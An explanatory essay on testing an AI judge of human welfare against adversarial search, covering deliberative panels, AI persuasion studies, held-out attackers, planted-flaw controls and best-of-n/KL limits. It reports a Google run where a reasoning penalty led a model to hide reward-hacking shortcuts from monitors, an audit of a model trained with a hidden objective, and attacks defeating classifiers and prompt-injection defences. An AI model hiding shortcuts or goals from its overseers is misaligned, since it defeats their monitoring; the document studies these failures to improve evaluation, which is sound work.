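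Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, thought Rosati had shown that the ideal adviser is puzzling but not impossible. Rosati's objections also apply only to accounts that require the adviser to have *all* the information, so they don't apply to an adviser who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. Shemmer, however, thinks the impossibility argument succeeds against the standard account.

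Another reply is to replace the single adviser with a parliament. Several versions of the person develop from different starting points and along different paths, then vote and bargain. The post by crazy88 argues that this avoids all four of Sobel's objections except the one about being better off dead. But no member has lived every life, so members may still misjudge lives they haven't lived.

Sobel himself later defended idealization against a different challenge from David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We change a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show, but if the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answered that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compares this to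 a careful ice-cream tasting, in which people cleanse their palates, arrive equally hungry and try the flavours in different orders. These precautions make sense even though there is no fact about someone's favourite flavour apart from what they like.

The impossibility argument only slightly weakens a test in which people compare one city with the lives they know, but its second premise still makes the contented city hard to judge. No panelist knows what it is like to be unable to form new wishes, and a panelist who spent a year finding out might come back unable to want anything else. So the panel has to rely on descriptions, and perhaps on reports from people whose wishes were dulled for a time by illness or medication. Those reports are imperfect evidence because, unlike the city's residents, most of these people were not satisfied.

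### Different ways of reflecting, different answers

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith asks what would determine which kind of reflection is the right one. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, they should be an egoist, and if it doesn't, they should stay an altruist. After reading it, they would say that it had opened their eyes. In another example, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard such time as the highest good, although they previously cared more about other things, and it is unclear whether they have discovered something or become addicted.

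Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with all of them. The first is to look for a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks. Full information is the obvious candidate, but it does not determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. The order in which people learn things may also change what they conclude.

Another way is to use the procedure the person currently favours. People are often torn about this too, and some favour procedures that would lock in their present beliefs before they learn anything. The third way is to use the procedure they would favour after ideal reflection. This is circular, and it is also far too easy to satisfy, because someone who brainwashes a person into wanting only paperclips can probably make them grateful for the brainwashing too.

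Deliberation also has no obvious stopping point. If someone proposes that ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, one can ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

One hopeful reply is that most reasonable procedures might lead to similar conclusions, and even if they don't, their conclusions may overlap a great deal. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and a choice that nearly all of them reject is probably a mistake. A commenter on the essay suggested that people move in small steps, approving each before taking the next, and start with the obvious ones, such as removing the threat of imminent catastrophe. The commenter granted that even these early steps involve value judgments.

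Carlsmith concludes that no idealized self has final authority. Idealized selves are possible advisers, and people have to choose which ones to listen to.

This makes "what people would endorse on reflection" too vague for a developer to use as a reference standard. A developer claiming robustness has to specify the procedure, including who takes part, what they read, in what order and for how long, and should set it before seeing any results. Otherwise, if the judge approves of the contented city, the developer can keep changing the procedure until a panel approves too.

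### Values that reflection may not repair

Suppose someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they once swallowed a pill designed to cause this belief. The belief might still be true, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, human values have a similar problem, because natural selection shaped them by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, with no tendency to favour moral truth. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments would mean for choosing which values AI systems should follow.

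A panel's dismay at the contented city, where people form no new wishes, is easy to question on evolutionary grounds. Ancestors who always wanted more may well have left more descendants than those who were content, so the dismay could reflect what was useful for reproduction rather than what makes a life go well. Evolution presumably also gave people their liking for satisfaction, so the same argument can undermine approval of the city just as easily.

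More reflection may not help, because people who examine one value have to rely on others with the same origin. In the most ambitious version of the argument, all our values are wrong beyond repair, and no procedure that starts from them can be trusted. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial" and regard the versions that target all our values as arguably the least plausible. If an argument would overturn most of what someone believes, they may have more reason to doubt it than to give up those beliefs. Narrower versions, such as those against favouring one's own species, leave people with other values they can use to correct the mistake.

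Sharon Street, who made one of the best-known arguments of this kind, draws a different conclusion. She is a *constructivist*: she thinks moral facts depend on what a certain procedure would produce when applied to people's own attitudes. Our attitudes settle what good etiquette is, so nobody worries that evolution has misled us about it. On Street's view, there is likewise no independent moral truth for a panel that reflects properly to miss.

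Dale and Saad think this offers less protection than it seems. People could be wrong about constructivism itself, and evolution may also have influenced how plausible they find it. The procedure might also lead people to discard a value once they consider its origin. For example, someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong could drop this belief after learning why humans tend to hold it.

If evolution has distorted all human values in the same direction, no human panel will reveal the distortion, and a judge that disagreed with every panel might be right. This possibility is hard to act on. The narrower arguments are easier to use, because a developer can add the evolutionary explanation to some groups' reading material and check whether their verdict on the city changes.

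### What deliberation does to people's judgments

Asking people to reflect is not enough. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics a set of trolley problems, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, in varying order. They also used a version of a problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the original problem, most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone, but most prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as one in which 400 die.

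The order and the wording influenced the philosophers' answers about as much as those of the other academics. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case, and this did not reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or had held a stable opinion beforehand. But the delay was short, and nobody heard opposing arguments or talked to anyone. The researchers also chose puzzles known to produce these effects. The results therefore provide little evidence about what several days of discussion would do.

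*America in One Room* was a much more thorough attempt. In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States met in Texas for a long weekend to discuss five political issues. They read balanced briefings, talked in small moderated groups and questioned experts from both sides, while a control group only answered the surveys. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) reported large changes in opinion, mostly towards the other party's position. Among Republicans, for example, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%.

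The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the event caused these changes, but the experiment could not show that the new opinions were better. Some of the change may have come from the briefings or the pleasant company. Everyone also attended the same event with the same materials, so we cannot tell whether a second event with other materials would have changed people's opinions in the same way. A year later the participants still voted differently from the control group, which the organizers attributed mainly to greater political engagement.

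An AI system can also mediate the discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the *Habermas Machine* in experiments with 5,734 people. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a statement with broad predicted support, the members criticize it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together.

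The method's success is impressive, but it would be a risky reference standard for a welfare judge because it searches for text that people will endorse. The system did not check facts, so it could have helped a group agree on something false. A statement that everyone accepts may also avoid the question. For example, a group divided about the contented city might agree that it is safe and prosperous and that its residents' freedom matters, without deciding whether the city is good.

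### When someone steers the discussion

A panel that deliberates is easier to influence than one that just reads and votes, because it spends hours listening to arguments. AI systems can now make very persuasive ones. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

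Persuasion can change people's views even when it is open. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a chatbot on 3,160 people, having it covertly argue against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21 points.

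This is reassuring about chatbots that slip in an occasional remark, but deliberation is much more like the open conversation. If one conversation raised approval of the contented city by 21 points, from 40% to 61%, it would reverse the majority. But the experiment covered only one policy, and opinions about an imaginary city may be easier or harder to change.

People should change their minds when they hear a good argument, so being persuaded doesn't mean they were misled. But a persuasive argument can still be inaccurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate.

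Waiting a few weeks before the final vote may not undo the influence either. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI talk with people and argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that much lower two months later. The AI was arguing for the truth, but there is no obvious reason why only true conclusions should last.

So a developer should at least keep the judge, and other models from the same company, out of the discussion. If the judge explains its 96 points to the panel, it may win people over, and their agreement would then be evidence of how persuasive it is. Debate between AI systems can give people arguments on both sides, but it also needs to be tested.

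### Twelve groups and two votes

To test the contented city, the developer could recruit 180 people who had no part in training or testing the judge and divide them at random into 12 groups of 15. The groups have different moderators and no contact with each other. Everyone reads the original description and votes in private. They then get a briefing that states outright that nobody in the city can form new wishes, and hear one advocate for the city and one against it. After a day of questions and discussion, they vote in private again, and they vote a last time six weeks later. A control group of similar people casts the same three votes with no briefing or discussion.

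In six groups the advocate for the city speaks first, and in the other six the advocate against it does. The same two advocates visit all the groups and swap sides in half of them, so each combination of order and side occurs in three groups. The swap applies a suggestion Carlsmith discusses, that it counts against a way of persuading people if it would have worked whatever its content. If groups approve of the city whenever Ana defends it and reject it whenever she attacks it, she is persuading them whichever side she argues.

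Here are two results such a test might give, with the share of people who approve of the city.

| Possible result | Who speaks first | Before discussion | After discussion | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Advocate for | 58% | 30% | 26% |
| Settled | Advocate against | 60% | 27% | 25% |
| Unsettled | Advocate for | 58% | 41% | 57% |
| Unsettled | Advocate against | 60% | 68% | 59% |

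With the settled result, people reject the city whichever side they hear first and still reject it six weeks later, so the judge's 96 points count as a false acceptance. With the unsettled result, people move towards whichever side spoke last, and the effect wears off. The last vote still shows a majority in favour, but the discussion didn't support it, so the developer should report the case as undecided.

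The 180 votes are worth less than 180 independent ones because members of a group influence each other. If *n* people sit in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the votes of two people in the same group, the effective number of votes is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With *ρ* = 0.2, the 180 people count as about 47, and the margin of error for an evenly split vote grows from 7 percentage points to 14. This is why many small groups are better than a few large ones.

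Even so, the procedure requires too many people to use on every scenario. Applying it to 300 bad cities would take 3,600 groups and 54,000 people. A developer could instead have ordinary panels rate all of the cities and convene deliberating groups for a random sample of 20 or 30. If deliberation reverses few of the panels' verdicts, the panels' ratings are probably good enough for the rest.

Suppose that all 12 groups reject the contented city. If each group's verdict were a coin toss, the chance of all 12 agreeing either way would be about 1 in 2,000. Such agreement rules out one forceful participant, a lucky order of speakers or an unusual moderator as the explanation. It is also some evidence against Carlsmith's worry that the result depends on the details of the procedure, though only for the details that varied between groups.

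Agreement among deliberating groups does not rule out mistakes that all the groups share. If each group independently has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority of 11 groups will be right about 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 groups almost always. But if every group lacks the same crucial fact in one scenario out of ten, the majority will be wrong in roughly that tenth of cases, however many groups there are.

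The groups share several things that could cause this. They read the same briefing, so if its writers did not know about the drug in the concealed city's water, all 12 groups may approve of that city with great confidence. Having two teams write separate briefings would help, unless both teams rely on the same description. Participants from one country also share a culture, and all participants share evolution's influence on human values. Some arguments also convince nearly everyone even though they are wrong.

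That last problem gets worse if the developer uses a search and also lets it write the case that the city's advocate presents. Like the search that produces Armstrong's marketing worlds, it will then favour whatever persuades people, including arguments that worked on earlier groups. Keeping the groups apart doesn't protect against this, because every group hears the same argument.

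## Testing with attackers the AI was not trained against

Once a developer trusts its panel's verdicts, it can look for bad cities that the judge approves. Suppose a search program finds the contented city and 500 others like it. The developer trains the judge to reject them and runs the same program again, and the judge now rejects every bad city the program finds.

The judge may have learned that a good life includes the ability to form new wishes, or it may have learned how this program writes, for example that it tends to put bad news in remarks about public health. Running the program a third time cannot show which, because the judge would pass either way, but a different attacker might. If another team moves the loss of wishes into a paragraph about schools and the judge gives that city 96 points, the training corrected the judge's scoring for only one kind of description.

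Evaluators can hold out attackers just as they can hold out panels. Once someone has used what an attacker found to improve the judge, the next test needs a new attacker.

A developer that already has several kinds of attacker can estimate how well a new kind would do by leaving each one out of training in turn. With five attackers, it would train five versions of the judge, each on what four of the attackers found, and test each version against the one left out. Suppose the versions accept 1% of the bad cities from attackers they were trained against and 30% of those from the attacker left out. The 30% is the better estimate for a new attacker, but it may still be too low, because the developer thought of all five attackers and an outsider may try something else.

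### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to this reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. During it, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

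Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled and the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop is much larger because it counts words, and the model presumably also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small experiment. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

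The penalty on Google's model is like an attacker that a welfare judge was trained against. It could catch the shortcuts the model wrote about, and training against it reduced the writing more than the shortcuts themselves. Similarly, a developer who trains a judge on everything one search program finds may end up with a judge that passes that program's test but still makes most of its old errors. The comparison is loose, because Google's model was misbehaving and a judge may only be mistaken.

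*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes these figures and adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

### Go programs that lost again

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program that won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker plays badly enough that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo by leading it into a type of position that KataGo misjudges. This happened even though Go should be an easy place to build a robust AI, because the best programs play far better than any person, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and the winner is never in doubt.

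In December 2022 KataGo's developer started including such positions in its practice games, and KataGo gradually became immune to the attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of the games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first trains the program on positions from known attacks. The second alternates between training an attacker and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaces KataGo's type of neural network with another, in case the original type caused the weakness.

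| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attackers were also cheap. The one in the first row needed 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, and the one in the second row less than 5%. (The percentages are not a ranking of the defences, because the programs did not all look equally far ahead.)

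Most of the new attackers exploited a variant of the original weakness. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one variant to the next. Another new attacker exploited an unrelated mistake that nobody had been defending against, and won 91% of its games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to its training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024.

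A judge that has just learned to reject the contented city is in roughly the same position as KataGo in early 2023. It has beaten the attacker it was trained against, but on this evidence, that success is a poor guide to how it will do against the next one.

A language model that judges welfare might be expected to do better than the Go programs. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs' weakness arises because they learn by playing against themselves. A language model learns from far more varied material, and it can reason in words about a description unlike any it has seen. But welfare is harder to judge in other ways, because there are many more ways to describe a city than to place a stone, and no set of rules determines whether the city is good.

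Enough patches might also work eventually. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Over their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Wang and colleagues had similarly thought that much more training might make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical, but by mid-2024 it had not.

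### Minutes to find a failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used people as attackers in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* and measured how long they took to get past a classifier. They used injuries in fiction as a simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and added one more, and the classifier was meant to block any new sentence in which a character gets hurt. The team wanted it to almost never miss an injury.

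The researchers first trained a classifier on ordinary fan fiction. They then paid contractors to write stories that fooled it, used a language model to reword those stories, and gave the contractors a tool that helped them edit a story until it fooled the classifier. After each of these three rounds, they trained a new classifier on everything found so far.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
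|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

On ordinary stories, the two classifiers are indistinguishable, even though one takes twice as long to fool. Only the attack revealed the difference.

A test of a welfare judge could copy this experiment's precautions. The researchers randomly assigned contractors to classifiers each day without telling them which one they were attacking, and other people had to confirm that every supposed failure contained an injury. The times are still imprecise, and the true figure for the 44-minute estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67 minutes.

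Doubling the time is progress, but at 26 minutes per failure, one person with the tool would find about 92 failures in a 40-hour week. The final classifier had also trained on failures found in both of these ways, so neither figure comes from a kind of attack it had not trained against.

A less formal result suggests that such an attack would have found worse failures than the contractors did. The failures the contractors found in the final classifier seemed somewhat milder than those in the first, and many were borderline. But when the researchers used the same tool, they found more serious failures with direct injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. The milder results were therefore partly due to the contractors and not only to improvements in the classifier.

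Ziegler later told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with what the team had hoped for. The classifier had improved against the kinds of attack it trained on, but had probably made little progress against some others. The team also added a note to its original announcement, conceding that the tone had been too positive for such weak results, though the measurements had not changed. "Twice as hard to fool" and "still fails every 26 minutes" describe the same classifier, and a developer reporting on a welfare judge should publish the second kind of figure along with the first.

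The classifier was tiny by current standards, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of its failures came from limited ability. A current model would surely notice more injuries. But they expected much the same situation with larger models, because those models would still fail to understand some things that people understand.

### What the attackers need

Many defences for image classifiers have withstood only the attacks their designers tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences and got past all of them. Most of the designers had tested their own defences before publishing, but their attacks were too weak. No single attack would have beaten all 13, so the researchers studied how each defence worked and fitted the attack to it. Defences for language models have failed in a similar way. In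 *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 defences against malicious prompts. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most had originally been reported to hold attackers to success rates near zero.

A test of a welfare judge should use attackers from outside the team that built it. The builders will tend to look for failures in places they have already repaired, and they have a reason to stop looking early. But outside attackers also need to be skilled. Redwood's contractors had not built the classifier, and the failures they found were milder than those its builders found.

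The attackers should know how the judge works, including its instructions, how the developer trained it, and which earlier attacks succeeded. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that an attacker knows the defence. A search program in ordinary use will not have access to the developer's notes, but it can learn a lot about a judge's errors if it receives enough scores. The attackers in the Go studies had no access to KataGo's internal settings and could only observe how it responded to positions. A judge that withstands well-informed attackers will probably withstand equally capable ones who know less, while the reverse is much less likely.

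The attackers also need freedom to adapt. The developer first freezes the judge, and the attackers then see its scores and change their approach as they learn. A list of 1,000 bad cities written in advance is a fixed attack, however varied the list, and KataGo quickly learned to beat attacks of that kind. If the developer repairs the judge halfway through, the attackers have to start again.

Evaluators should use the reference standard to decide whether an attack succeeded. If a score of 80 from the judge were enough, an attacker could win by submitting a pleasant town that deserves its score, and the audit of AI judges found that the successes a judge counts can be mostly false. A panel should rate the attackers' cities blind. It should also rate how bad each city is, because attackers who are paid for every success will start to submit more borderline cases. Fifty cities that 55% of the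 panel calls bad are a much smaller problem than one that everybody finds horrifying.

For the contented city, the developer might hire three outside teams, give each the judge's full instructions and repair history, and allow them a month to submit any descriptions they like. A city would count as a successful attack if the judge accepts it and the panel calls it bad. Every judge being compared must also face the same amount of searching, so the developer needs a way to measure it.

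### When the attackers find nothing

If the month ends and no team has found a bad city that the judge accepts, the judge may be sound, or the attackers may not have been good enough.

In the Go experiments, after nine rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker won 81% of its games against the defended program, but only 4% when the program looked ahead eight times as much. Training this attacker further hardly helped, and a second new attacker got stuck in the same way. But the attacker from the ninth round, which the program had not trained against, won 42% of its games even when the program looked ahead 16 times as much again. Anyone who had tried only the two new attackers would have wrongly concluded that the program was nearly safe as long as it looked far enough ahead.

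During the nine rounds, three of the attackers did poorly against the versions of the program they were meant to beat, which made those versions look robust. The ninth attacker beat those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three attackers had got stuck in training.

Laboratories address this problem with a *positive control*. When technicians test blood for a virus, they also test a sample known to contain it. If the test misses the virus in that sample, a negative result from a patient cannot be trusted. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for image classifiers. An attack allowed to change an image without limit should defeat any classifier, so if it does not, the attack is faulty.

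The equivalent for a welfare judge is a second judge with a deliberate flaw. The developer could train a copy to ignore whether people can form new wishes, check that it still rates ordinary towns normally, and give the attackers both judges without saying which is which. The attackers would get the same time and information for each judge, but would not be told about the flaw. If they find a bad city that the flawed copy accepts but none that the real judge accepts, their failure against the real judge is stronger evidence that it is robust.

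Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, with no access to its internals or training data. The exercise revealed that if this team had examined an unknown model the same way and found nothing, that would have been very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

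Redwood's experiment had a weaker control. The same contractors attacked the first classifier and found a failure every 13 minutes, so they clearly knew how to attack a classifier. But that classifier's flaws were left over from its training, and nobody knew in advance what they were.

How much a control changes the conclusion can be worked out roughly. If attackers find an existing flaw with probability *p*, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that the judge is sound by

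1 / (1 − p).

With *p* = 0.9 the odds rise tenfold, and with *p* = 0.05 they barely change. The developer usually does not know *p*, but the control helps estimate it.

Suppose the judge has a 20% chance of being sound before the test. The attackers are equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong attackers find a serious flaw 90% of the time, and weak ones find it 5% of the time. The planted flaw is as hard to find as a real one.

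| What the attackers achieved | Chance that the judge is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet, because the test has not started | 20% |
| Found nothing in the judge, and there was no control | 32% |
| Found nothing in the judge or in the flawed copy | 22% |
| Found nothing in the judge but broke the flawed copy | 63% |

Without the flawed copy as a control, a month of failed attacks raises the chance that the judge is robust only from 20% to 32%, because weak attackers would have failed anyway. If the attackers break the copy, they are about 95% likely to be strong, and the chance that the judge is robust is nearly double that 32%. If they fail on the copy too, the developer has learned almost nothing about the judge and should hire other attackers.

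More controls have limited value, because even if the developer were certain that the attackers are strong, the chance that the judge is sound would be only 71%. Strong attackers still miss one flaw in ten, so the developer needs better attackers or several independent teams to raise that chance further.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the planted flaw is as hard to find as a real one. If weak attackers had a 50% chance of finding it, breaking the copy would raise the figure only to 38%, barely higher than with no control. Developers will be tempted to plant easy flaws because they want the control to succeed. It is better to plant several flaws of varying difficulty, such as one that affects every city without new wishes and one that matters only when three conditions hold together, and to report which ones the attackers missed.

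Developers can't plant kinds of flaws they haven't imagined, so a team that finds every planted flaw has shown only that it can find the kinds developers think of. Before 2022, someone testing attackers on Go programs would hardly have thought to plant the weakness that Wang and colleagues found, because it seemed so unlikely in such a strong program. A team is more likely to find unexpected flaws if it searches freely, which is a reason to prefer attackers whose methods differ from one another and from the developer's own.

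## Limits on how hard the attacker may search

Three outside teams that find nothing wrong with a judge in a month might find something in a year. A developer who claims that the judge withstands any amount of searching is claiming that it makes no errors at all, because an attacker who can try every description will eventually reach the ones it gets wrong. No test could show that, and it is almost certainly false for a language model. If the developer instead claims that the judge is robust without stating how much searching it withstands, no successful attack could refute the claim, because the developer could always answer that the attacker had searched unreasonably hard.

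Suppose a judge accepts 1 bad city in a million, and an attacker tries bad cities at random.

| Bad cities tried | Chance that the judge accepts at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

The judge is the same in every row.

### Units of search

The number of random tries measures an attacker's effort only if the attacker searches at random. Developers can use several other units, but each leaves something out.

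| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Descriptions drawn from a fixed source | How good the source is at writing bad cities that score well |
| Queries | Times the attacker sees a score | What the attacker works out between queries |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations | Better search methods |
| Expert hours | Time that skilled people spend | Their skill and their tools |
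| KL divergence | How far the search shifts the distribution of descriptions | Whether the shift is towards good cities or bad ones |

These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. Redwood's contractors fooled the final classifier much faster with the editing tool than without it, so even an hour of the same people's time can amount to more or less search, depending on their tools.

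The gap between samples and computation can be enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models, which score how good a chatbot's answers are. They ran a program that keeps swapping pieces of a text to raise its score, and it took about eight hours. The chatbot Llama 2 would produce the winning text about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. Measured in samples, no attacker could ever afford this search, yet it cost a working day of computing. (The text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, so the program had not found a spectacular error. But it had reached a region that sampling never would.)

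KL divergence needs a definition. If the source writes description *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), and the search returns it with probability *P*(*x*), the divergence is the sum over all descriptions of

*P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in *nats*. A search that changes nothing has a divergence of zero. A search that discards the lower-scoring half of the descriptions makes each remaining description twice as likely, so its divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The measure is popular because it also applies to training, where a model's outputs shift gradually and there is no obvious number of samples to count.

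### Choosing the best of n

The simplest search draws *n* descriptions from a source, has the judge score them, and returns the highest-scoring one.

A description's rank *u* is the share of the source's output that the judge scores no higher than that description. For a single draw, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of *n* draws returns a rank below *u* only if all *n* draws rank below *u*, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The derivative of *u*ⁿ is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, so the search returns a description of rank *u* that many times as often as a single draw does. Since *u* is at most 1, **no description, and therefore no kind of failure, becomes more than *n* times as likely**.

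The limit also follows without calculus. The search can return a disastrous city only if at least one of its *n* draws is disastrous, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance for one draw. This is true no matter how bad the judge's scores are.

The KL divergence is the average of log(*n u*ⁿ⁻¹) over what the search returns. This equals log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*, and for the best of *n* draws that average is −1/*n*. The divergence is therefore

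log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a source has two equally likely outputs. Choosing the best of many draws almost always returns the better output, which is only twice as likely as before, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the source hardly ever produces the same output twice, as with long descriptions of cities.

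Limiting the KL divergence provides much weaker protection than limiting *n*. Suppose the source writes a disastrous city once in a billion descriptions. A search that aims straight at such cities, and returns one with probability *α*, has a divergence of about *α* log(*α*/*q*), where *q* is the one-in-a-billion chance. (This approximation from Kwa and colleagues works for small *α*, and the last column below uses the full formula.)

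| *n* | KL divergence of best of *n*, at most | Chance of disaster with best of *n*, at most | Chance of disaster with the worst search of equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1 in 100 million | 8% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1 in 10 million | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1 in a million | 32% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 1 in 100,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 65% |

The difference arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely outcomes become, and a logarithm makes even a factor of 300 million look small. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. Some of these measures give more weight to the largest factors. The most extreme is the logarithm of the single largest factor, which is at most log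 *n* for the best of *n*. A developer who worries about disasters should report that factor as well as the KL divergence.

### When more search makes things worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true quality of answers changes as one searches harder for answers that an imperfect judge scores highly. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the *gold* model, in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then searched for answers that a smaller model scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

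The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best of *n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* describes how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly the judge's errors then reduce it. Both differ between the two methods. For best of *n*, the formula peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, quality would peak at 6.25 nats, or about the best of 1,400 samples. All the improvement would be gone at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples.

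Nobody has tested the formula that far. Gao and colleagues proposed it after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. That is a successful extrapolation, though over a modest range.

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more searching. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best of *n*, both to reach the same quality and to degrade it afterward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different search methods. A model can build up a lot of KL divergence through changes that don't affect the score, and a small, targeted change can do a lot of damage with little KL divergence.

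A developer could draw the same curve for a welfare judge. A search would return the judge's top-rated city out of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, many times for each number, and a blind panel would rate the winners. If the panel's ratings start to fall while the judge's keep rising, searching harder no longer helps. The contented city might first appear among the winners at *n* = 10,000, after smaller searches had returned increasingly pleasant ordinary towns.

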